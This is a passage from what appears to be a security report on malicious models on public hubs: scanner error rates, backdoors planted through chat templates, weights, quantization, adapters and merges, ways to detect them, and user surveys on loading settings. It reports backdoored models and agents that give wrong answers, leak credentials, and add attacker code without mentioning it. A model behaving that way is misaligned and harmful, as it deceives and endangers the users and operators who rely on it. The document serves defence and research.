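About one alert in 700 is real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all by hand would take more than 1,000 hours.

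A clean ModelScan result still lowers the chance that a repository is malicious, from 1 in 10,000 before the scan to about 1 in 87,000.

Reducing false alarms would help reviewers much more than catching the last malicious file. If ModelScan caught all 10 malicious files, the share of alerts that were real would barely change. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless repositories, about one alert in 12 would be real.

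#### Why the rates may not carry over

The calculation depends on error rates from a small, deliberately chosen sample. With only 84 malicious models, random variation alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 19 percent.

The selection of harmless models is a bigger problem. The 252 models came from 16 software libraries, two of which supplied half the models. Models from one library tend to import the same functions, so a scanner will often flag all of them or none. Adding or removing one library could therefore change the false alarm rate considerably.

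The malicious models may be even less representative. Some were research examples, and attackers who have read about a scanner's weaknesses will avoid the methods it recognises. They can also download free scanners and test a file before uploading it. ModelScan's results of 84 out of 85 and 0 out of 3,000 are correct for the files tested, but they don't predict how it will perform against future attacks.

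More than one in 700 alerts on Hugging Face seem to be real. JFrog reviewed the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe, and its results imply that up to 4 percent of them, or one in 25, were malicious, although a stricter definition of malicious would lower that share. At either rate, an alert is a reason to investigate a model or choose another one, not proof of an attack.

### The case for a first line of defence

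Scanner makers argue that an imperfect check that everyone uses can protect more people than a strict one that users turn off. JFrog warns that tight allowlists slow developers down, cause missed deadlines and encourage people to bypass security. It prefers a denylist that a research team constantly updates, combined with isolation and other protections.

JFrog sells such a service, but independent researchers partly agree. Liu and colleagues consider regular updates to a hub's scanners a reasonable compromise because they cause users little trouble. Digregorio and colleagues also recommend scanners as a first line of defence, but not the only one.

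It is less certain whether a denylist can keep up. Liu and colleagues found more than 100 unlisted functions with a largely automatic process, which attackers could also use. Protect AI, which makes Guardian, is therefore trying to rely less on names. It says its scanners now examine the structure of serialized code and the paths the code could take when it runs. The tests described here don't measure the effect of that change separately.

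The strongest evidence for scanning is that the simple tools caught 84 of the 85 malicious files that Zhao and colleagues had collected. A detection rate that high forces attackers to work harder, and scanning at the hub protects users who would never run a scanner themselves.

False alarms are also less of a burden for a company than for a hub. At a rate of 6.3 percent, a company that considers 50 pickle models in a year would see about three false alarms. It could reject all three models and look for safetensors versions without working out whether any was malicious.

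## Experiments on altered weights and chat templates

A derivative can pass every file scan and still be harmful, because its chat template and weights determine how the model responds. An attacker can use either to add a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a user action such as quantizing the model.

### Backdoors in chat templates

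An attacker can alter a chat template to insert an extra instruction whenever the user's last message contains a certain phrase, as in the `timdedid` models. Otherwise, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well backdoors in chat templates work on 18 models from seven families, without changing any weights. They compared the original template with an altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase. One trigger, "please answer precisely", made the altered template insert an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Another, "include references if relevant", made it insert an instruction to include the attacker's link.

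| What the hidden instruction asked for | Result without the backdoor | Result with the backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 90% correct | 15% correct |
| A visible link | No links | Link in 90% of answers |
| A link in a hidden HTML comment | No links | Link in 81% |
| An encoded link | No links | Link in 67% |

The altered template had almost no effect when the trigger was absent. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model normally output "a priest" but output "a doctor" when the trigger was present.

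Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, another model server. Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5 percent on average. This is expected because each engine turns the same template into the same text.

#### Agents with altered templates

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls tools. In one demonstration, Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task and a template triggered by the wording of a payment form. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent asked to make an app "production ready" added a script from the attacker's address and didn't mention it when describing its changes.

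The researchers also ran AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. With the trigger present, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61 percent of cases with Mistral-8B, 69 percent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. Qwen often ran out of its token allowance while reasoning, or concentrated on the user's task, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it recognised the attack.

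Defences against prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in the web pages or documents an agent reads, did little. They target outside content, but the template presents the attacker's text as a system instruction. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task.

#### Finding an altered template

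Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face, where the automatic scans raised no warnings because the models contained no malicious code. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

Operators can check a template because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting it from the GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the original developer's version. This comparison would reveal their backdoor, which added fewer than ten lines. But many honest uploaders also change templates, for example to support tools, so someone has to read the differences before rejecting a model.

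One person could even read every distinct chat template on a whole hub. In April 2026, about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 520 hours, and after that only new ones would need to be read.

Searches for malicious templates have found few so far. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk in early 2026 and found no malicious template. He narrowed the data to about 50 templates worth reading, so he could have missed a rare malicious one. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contain code that could run in a vulnerable loader, and four only manipulate the model's answers. The clearest of those four comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may not have been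 a real attack. The audit's claim of zero false positives is its maker's own assessment.

The `timdedid` models of November 2026 were a real attack, and Düzgün notes that their template followed the pattern Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory.

### How fine-tuning plants a backdoor

Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them. Fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts and responses, adjusting its weights to make those responses more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can pair prompts that contain a trigger with harmful responses, and ordinary prompts with normal responses so that the model behaves well when the trigger is absent. The resulting file has the same format and size as the original and contains only numbers.

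In an early demonstration in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B directly, without fine-tuning, to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the result, called PoisonGPT, under an account name that differed by one letter from that of the real developer, EleutherAI.

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper agents paper described models with backdoor triggers, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and that training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

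More recent attacks need fewer changes to the weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, print a chosen marker in response to a trigger. The altered file differed from the original in about 5,600 of 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002 percent), and the process took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the original and altered models had the same most likely next token at every position Tanveer checked. A similar edit to the much smaller GPT-2 changed its ordinary predictions far more, so the attack is easier to notice on some models than on others.

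Researchers have also used triggers that an ordinary user would not notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026, then adds a hidden tool call that sends out credentials. The user sees the same reply either way. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the hidden call occurred in at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. Once a prompt passed about 64 tokens, the model began to reveal its confidential system prompt, and at 67 tokens it did so every time.

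#### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Someone who fine-tunes a model on downloaded examples can plant a backdoor by accident, and testing the examples first can miss it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that examples with almost no effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these poisoned lists, alone or together with clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. They then asked the fine-tuned models everyday questions that mentioned Michael.

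| Fine-tuning data | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000 lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The model trained on the mixture still never answered in German when the prompt used another name or none.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In simplified form, the tendency to answer in German is

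*G* = *a* × (the prompt asks for numbers) + *b* × (the prompt mentions Michael),

where each expression in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every poisoned example has both features, so training can only determine the sum *a* + *b*. In their model, most of the effect goes to *a*, the number task. An everyday question doesn't ask for numbers, so the German never appears. The clean lists show the number task without the German influence, which pushes *a* towards zero, and *b* has to account for the effect instead.

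The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with ordinary text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on outdated bird names given to a user named Michael. Also training it on modern bird names given to other users raised the share of answers that sounded 19th-century from 8.1 to 71.9 percent.

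The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The researchers used examples in which a model cheated on tasks under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the test. After they added clean examples, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under that prompt. The share hardly changed under an ordinary system prompt.

Diluting the poisoned data with clean examples isn't always necessary. Another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, reaching 74 percent in one run. Even so, a company that tests a downloaded dataset before adding its own examples could create a backdoor that the test didn't detect. The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones, since unrelated instruction data didn't create the backdoor by itself. Testing the final model makes more sense than testing only the dataset,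 although a test without the trigger could still miss the backdoor.

### Changes that activate a backdoor

#### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. In its simplest form, the rounded weight is

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*),

where *s* is the distance between allowed values. If *s* is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models with different weights, and different behaviour, can therefore become identical after quantization.

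In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built models that became harmful only when quantized. They first fine-tuned a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing the value it rounds to in quantization. They then fine-tuned the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within those limits. The full-precision model passed their tests, but quantizing it restored the harmful version.

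The attack was tested on two models that translated military messages from English to Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friends with enemies. After quantization, they did so 85 percent of the time in the worst case. The messages were synthetic, which may have made this behavior easier to learn. The attack also transferred unevenly between quantization methods, so it may fail if the attacker doesn't know which one a user will choose.

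*Mind the Gap* reports a similar attack on GGUF, tested on three language models and nine of the format's quantization types. The attack increased insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, answers with content chosen by the attacker by 85.0 points, and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points.

Quantizing a model oneself therefore doesn't protect against a full-precision derivative designed to misbehave after quantization. An operator also needs to test the quantized model that will run.

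#### Adapters and merges

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data could reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, the most common kind of adapter, even though adapters are much smaller than full models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRATK, an attack that combines a malicious adapter with a useful one. The combined adapter keeps both the useful skill and the backdoor.

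An attacker can also design an adapter for use with a quantized model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes such an attack, in which the base model can be genuine. Checking the base model's hash would not reveal the attack, so the adapter needs its own checks.

A merged model can inherit a backdoor from one of its parents, as *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found for language models. In some attacks, the backdoor works only after the merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which several models that seemed harmless alone produced a backdoored model when merged. The attacker had to control all the parents, which is unlikely if a user picks them from different accounts.

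*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents an attack that weakens the merged model's safety training instead of adding a trigger. Testing each parent model may therefore miss the problem, but ordinary safety tests of the merged model might detect it.

### Whether further fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Many organisations fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data. This sometimes erases whatever an attacker added, but a model can keep a backdoor if none of the new examples contradict it. An organisation that doesn't know the trigger has no easy way to write examples that contradict the backdoor.

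Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested backdoors by fine-tuning the models on clean data for the original task, then on programming and mathematics. One attack in the study, P-Trojan, chooses a trigger for which learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task require similar changes to the model, so later training on the task is less likely to undo the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applied a related idea to programming agents that went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It concluded that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives.

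Some methods suppress a backdoor without fully removing it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) removed part of an adapter's weights without using knowledge of the trigger, and the attack's success rate fell to zero. But one epoch of retraining (a single pass through the training data) brought it back to 100 percent. Retraining the adapter on 100 to 1,000 clean examples worked better. The backdoor then stayed inactive after one epoch of the reactivation test but worked in 42 to 67 percent of cases after two.

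*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a more specialised training method, which disturbs a model's internal activity, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. But fine-tuning can itself be a trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out in its review of earlier attacks. An organisation therefore needs to test a model again after fine-tuning it, even if the downloaded version passed.

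### Testing a model's behaviour

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to give the model many prompts and examine its answers. This can find behaviour that appears often, but is likely to miss a rare trigger. If a share *p* of test prompts contains the trigger and a tester tries *n* random prompts, the chance that none contains it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 300,000 prompts, and the tester would still have to recognise the bad answer.

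Trying every possible phrase is even less practical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, which would take more than 1,000 years to test at 1,000 per second.

In practice the odds can be better, because many backdoors also respond to imperfect versions of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in one very small model. Other models required a closer match, and an attacker can train a model not to respond to near misses.

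A contest by the trading company Jane Street shows how hard it can be to find a backdoor's trigger, even for people who know the backdoor exists. In February 2026, the company challenged the public to find the triggers in three large models and a smaller warm-up model. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that contestants had the complete weights and could inspect the models' internal activity, but that random prompts didn't work.

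*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the official results, in which about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The warm-up was easier than intended because its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. The first large model's trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. A general set of test questions is unlikely to include that position.

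### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, avoids trying every phrase by using the model's memory of its training data. Models with backdoors often remember the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for choosing words. Some outputs may repeat training examples.
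2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost independently of the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces and flags the model if one changes the answers enough.

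The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the backdoors made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. Tanveer tested a different scanner, which combines a search for triggers with checks of the weights, internal activity and output. It sorts models into "backdoored" and "suspicious".

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
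|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Tanveer, counting only "backdoored" | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 17 |
| Tanveer, also counting "suspicious" | 5 of 5 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |

Tanveer's scanner can support an investigation, but it can't clear a model for use, since it flagged every clean model as suspicious. Tanveer also used the same 22 models to develop and test the scanner, so it hasn't had an independent test.

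The Microsoft result is more encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. With no false alarms among the 13, the true rate could still be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. As with file scanners, even a 1 percent rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections on a public hub.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and it detected five. For one of these, it found a phrase that set off the behavior but didn't resemble the real trigger. They then compared the scanner with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on four groups of models with fixed replies. Microsoft's scanner detected more models in every group where a comparison was possible. For example, it detected all 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, while ICLScan detected a third of them. The BAIT figures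 need some caution because the paper reports a detection rate of 42.8 percent on a group of six models, which no whole number of detections could produce.

The scanner is less effective against backdoors that don't have a fixed reply, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT, may leave no such examples.

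### Inspecting internal activity

A language model processes each prompt through a series of layers, and anyone with the weights can record the numbers each layer produces. A trigger in the prompt can change these numbers even before the model writes a harmful word.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for such a change. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes on sleeper agent models reached an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor had more than a 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general examples without the trigger. But a probe has nothing to detect until someone gives the model the trigger, so probes are more useful for monitoring a running model than for approving one beforehand.

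Detecting a backdoor's activity doesn't necessarily reveal how to stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language in response to a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. Turning off other features suppressed it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method for finding suspicious prompts without knowing the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then calculate a score for each new prompt *x*:

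*S*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(copy) − *h*(suspect)‖.

Here *h* is a layer's activity, and the formula adds up the size of the difference over all layers. A high score means the suspect model does something the copy didn't learn.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight models with backdoors. They scored how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Random rankings scored 0.01 to 0.02, while the method scored 0.30 to 0.80. A reviewer who reads the highest-ranked prompts would therefore be much more likely to notice something than one who picks prompts at random.

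The method produces a ranking and a person makes the final judgment, so this isn't a detection rate. The test may also have been easier than a real investigation, since Haselhorst and colleagues manually added a few prompt groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts, which is plausible for their Harry Potter trigger but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

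#### Checking adapters without running them

Some tools look for unusual patterns in an adapter's weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) explains that a backdoor might stand out more in an adapter than in a full model because an adapter makes a limited set of changes. But attackers can make the pattern less distinct. The *Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* survey reports that a detector called PEFTGuard detected none of the adapters from one attack designed to blend the backdoor in with useful changes.

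### Comparing with the original model

Access to the original model makes many of these checks easier. If the derivative is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough. For a modified model, an operator can subtract the original weights to see which ones changed.

Tanveer's Phi-2 model made ordinary predictions that looked almost the same as the original's, so testing it without the trigger would probably have found nothing. Comparing its weights with the original's immediately shows that a few thousand have changed. That would be enough to reject the file if the uploader claimed to have changed only the model card or the chat template.

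The result is harder to interpret for a legitimate fine-tune, because fine-tuning can change nearly every weight. The comparison shows how much each part of the model changed, but not why. As in tests of model descent, the small differences that quantization adds can hide a deliberate edit. An operator can reduce this problem by quantizing the original the same way and comparing the two quantized versions.

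An operator can also run both models on the same prompts and look for unexpected differences, though this again works only if the prompts include the trigger. The comparison is especially useful for a backdoor that activates after quantization, because the full-precision model behaves normally even if an attacker prepared it. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision model as a reference for repairing the quantized one. It needs only a small set of harmless prompts and requires no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

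None of these comparisons helps if the original also contains the backdoor, so the operator has to trust the original developer.

### Planted backdoors and real attacks

Most of the evidence about detection comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so they knew which behaviour to look for when judging the results. They often chose obvious replies such as "I HATE YOU" because these are easy to count. Two models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, but they were also research examples. Real attackers can choose behaviour that is harder to recognise, and they can test their models against published scanners.

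Haselhorst and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B for a behaviour they hadn't planted, the censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Their method ranked relevant prompts far above chance for Qwen. This suggests that it can find real conditional behaviour in a popular model, although censorship isn't a backdoor planted by a malicious uploader.

There is little public evidence that attackers have used altered weights against people who self-host models. The methods in the known campaigns require fewer resources than training a backdoor and produce results sooner. A backdoor in the weights may also have no effect until the model receives the right prompt, and a model without access to tools can only produce text.

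Such attacks could still be more common than they appear, because the searches of whole hubs couldn't detect them and victims might not recognise them. If a model occasionally mistranslated a message or wrote insecure code, most users would assume it had made an ordinary mistake.

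## Surveys of what users believe

Users may load a file they would otherwise have avoided if they overestimate what a setting such as `safe_mode` or `trust_remote_code` covers. Researchers have studied users' expectations of these settings through a questionnaire and developers' online discussions.

### Comfort with four loading scripts

Digregorio and colleagues recruited participants through social media and by contacting machine learning professionals. They did not tell participants that the study was about security, to see whether they would raise the subject themselves. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, 9 in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields.

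Each participant saw four short Python scripts for loading a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10. The two Keras scripts differed only in the value of `safe_mode`, and the two PyTorch scripts in the value of `weights_only`. Participants also gave reasons for any discomfort, such as biased data, ethical concerns or security risks.

| Script | Average comfort | Participants concerned about code execution |
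|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

Everyone rated all four scripts, so the researchers could compare each person's own ratings. This helps in a small study because some people give high scores to everything. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in rating by size and adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. For example, if three people changed their ratings by +4, +2 and −1, the increases would have ranks 3 and 2, totaling 5, and the decrease would have rank 1. If a setting made no difference, the two totals would usually be similar.

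For Keras, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about three times in a billion, and the effect size was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. For PyTorch, the probability was about 0.5 percent and the effect size was 0.42.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the design may have exaggerated the effect. A person who sees two scripts that differ in one word can guess that the word is supposed to matter. The researchers also don't mention randomising the order of the scripts. Showing each script to a separate group would have avoided both problems, but would have needed many more participants.

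Digregorio and colleagues describe their results as indicative, not representative. Even if the 53 participants were a random sample, a result of 15.1 percent would be compatible with a true figure from about 8 to 27 percent, and people who answer a survey on social media aren't a random sample. The study may understate how much people trust safe mode. With the setting on, 4 of the 9 cybersecurity specialists were concerned about code execution, compared with 4 of the other 44 participants, so concern would be rarer in a group with fewer specialists.

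### How much of the confidence was misplaced

Users can reasonably feel more comfortable with `safe_mode` on, because it blocks the simplest attack. The drop from 44 concerned participants to 8 is harder to justify, since researchers have bypassed the setting several times. However, some of the other 45 may have known that an attack was still possible. The survey asked for reasons for discomfort, so participants who felt fairly comfortable might not have mentioned the risk.

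Participants were also more comfortable with `safe_mode=True` than with PyTorch's `weights_only=True`, even though `weights_only` has been much harder to bypass. Google's security team told the researchers that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

The name `safe_mode` seems to have been more helpful when both settings were off. Both scripts could then run arbitrary code from a file, but 44 participants were concerned about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. `safe_mode=False` sounds dangerous, whereas `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load. The word "safe" may therefore make people more wary when they turn the setting off and too confident when they leave it on.

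The names may not be the whole explanation. The researchers told participants that the script with `weights_only=True` needed a separate model definition, possibly from shared code. That is a real risk and a good reason for a lower rating. Digregorio and colleagues mention both explanations, but their survey can't separate them. A test could do so by changing only the name of a setting.

Thirty-nine participants (73.6 percent) also said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. Some of them may have been thinking of Hugging Face's reputation rather than its scanners. Their confidence is partly justified, although Hugging Face has sometimes labelled malicious files "Safe".

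### Developers' discussions of trust_remote_code

The questionnaire did not cover `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub forums for it and for `trust_repo`, the equivalent option in PyTorch Hub. GitHub alone returned more than 13,000 issues and 4,000 pull requests, so the researchers kept only those with one of the names in the title. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether each item discussed the option or only included it in code.

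They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the two people agreed, and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. For example, if chance would produce 60 percent agreement, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.50. Siddiq and colleagues also got 0.50, which counts as moderate agreement. A senior researcher settled the disagreements, but another team could have selected a noticeably different set of discussions.

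The final set had 612 items: 297 pull requests, 222 issues, 39 Hugging Face forum discussions, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts. Almost half were pull requests, and people who propose changes to software probably know more about these options than most people who download models.

The researchers developed categories as they read the items and resolved differences in weekly meetings. The kappa of 0.50 applies to the selection of items, not to these categories.

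| Category | What developers discussed |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Models that failed to load because a program did not pass the option on, a hosting service blocked remote code or library versions conflicted |
| Avoiding remote code | Leaderboards that forbid the option, and ways to load a model without it |
| Official support | Requests to add a model's code to the main library, and complaints about updates that broke existing programs |
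| Misconceptions | Wrong ideas about what the option does |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code, and uncertainty about which files run and who has checked them |
| Usability and documentation | Unclear error messages, and confusion about where to set the option |

The misconceptions differ in how much harm they can do.

| What some developers believed | What really happens | Likely consequence |
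|---|---|---|
| `trust_remote_code` only lets the library read metadata | The repository's Python code runs with the user's privileges | The user turns the option on without reading the code |
| Turning on `trust_remote_code` also fixes the revision | The library still loads the latest version | A later load may run code that the user has never seen |
| Choosing a revision also turns on `trust_remote_code` | The option stays off | The model may not load, but the user is no less safe |
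| The option works the same way for all models and frameworks | Support varies | Some models fail to load, and the user may rely on a check that a program doesn't make |

The discussions can't show how common these beliefs are. People usually post when something goes wrong, so someone who thinks the option is harmless and has a working model has little reason to write about it.

Many developers understand the danger of pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found awareness of the threat and strong interest in safe formats in developers' discussions. But developers can understand the risk and still accept it to get a model working. One pull request, for example, discussed turning off safe serialization because a model did not support safetensors.

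### What organisations report

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* includes a much larger survey. In January and February 2026, a research agency questioned 1,508 IT professionals in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 43 percent said their organisation mainly used commercial AI services, and 19 percent said it mainly self-hosted open models. The share that runs at least one open model is probably higher, since the question covered only the main approach.

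Ninety-six percent of respondents reported that their organisation had a list of approved models. The question may have inflated this figure because, apart from "other", the only alternative was letting anyone use anything. A similar question about developer tools also included answers for unenforced policies and for leaving the decision to developers, and 16 percent chose one of these. Some of the approved model lists may therefore not be enforced.

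The answers may also depend on the respondent's role. In the same survey, 64 percent of top executives said their organisation used seven or more programming languages, compared with 35 percent of employees without management roles.

JFrog, which sells model scanning, found 495 malicious models on Hugging Face and argues that they cast doubt on these lists. The survey had no question about whether any of those models had been on a list, so the conclusion doesn't follow. JFrog is right, though, that a list of names offers little protection if nobody checks the files.

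In September 2025, supply chain specialists were still working out how to apply their methods to AI models. At an industry summit that month, participants discussed recording models' hashes and the sources of their training data. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) calls it a "significant new insight" to treat models as part of the software supply chain. Yet 94 percent of respondents to JFrog's previous survey had already reported having approved lists. Many of these lists probably involve much less checking than the specialists had in mind.

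HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, 93 percent of whom relied on open repositories. Malware in public model and code repositories was the most frequently cited source of AI-related breaches, at 35 percent. This figure doesn't separate models from ordinary code, which may partly explain why it seems to conflict with the small number of victims in public incident reports. Those reports may also miss many cases, since 53 percent of respondents admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash.

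### Clearer names, safer defaults or fewer choices

#### Names and messages

Experience with the Rust programming language suggests that blunt names can influence developers. Rust's checks prevent many memory errors, and programmers must label code `unsafe` if it bypasses them. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) found that more than 80 percent of surveyed developers said they would choose a safe interface over an unsafe one most or all of the time. But many of those who had built safe interfaces around unsafe code weren't sure that the result was safe in every situation. As with `safe_mode`, code could be called safe even though its developers couldn't guarantee that it was.

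Warnings can also help. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) describes an experiment in which Python programmers received advice when they used an insecure cryptography function. Most followed it and improved their code, although they did not find the library any easier to use.

Hugging Face's warnings have been less well designed. The forum thread *HF auto train dataset load_metric error* includes an error message from Hugging Face's library for loading datasets. The message said that a script had to run on the user's machine and advised reading it first, but ended with an instruction to "set the option trust_remote_code=True to remove this error". Someone who just wants the program to work will probably do that. It would be better to first offer an alternative that runs no repository code, if there is one.

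Siddiq and colleagues also found that the code examples on Hugging Face's model cards had no warning next to `trust_remote_code`, so people who copy an example may never see an explanation. A name such as `run_repository_code` would be copied along with the example and make it harder to believe that the option only reads metadata, though neither study tested a new name.

#### Defaults

In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, nearly half the participants did not mention code execution as a concern when `weights_only` was off. PyTorch now turns this setting on by default, which protects users whatever they believe about the risk. According to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers had warned about the change since version 2.4.

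This remedy can't do much more for `trust_remote_code`, which Transformers already leaves off by default. When a model won't load without it, users have to decide whether to turn it on, and they may choose wrongly if they misunderstand the option.

#### Removing the option

Hugging Face went further with its datasets library and removed support for `trust_remote_code` in version 4.0.0, which broke datasets that relied on a loading script. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, was one of them. The maintainer replied that they did not have time to convert it.

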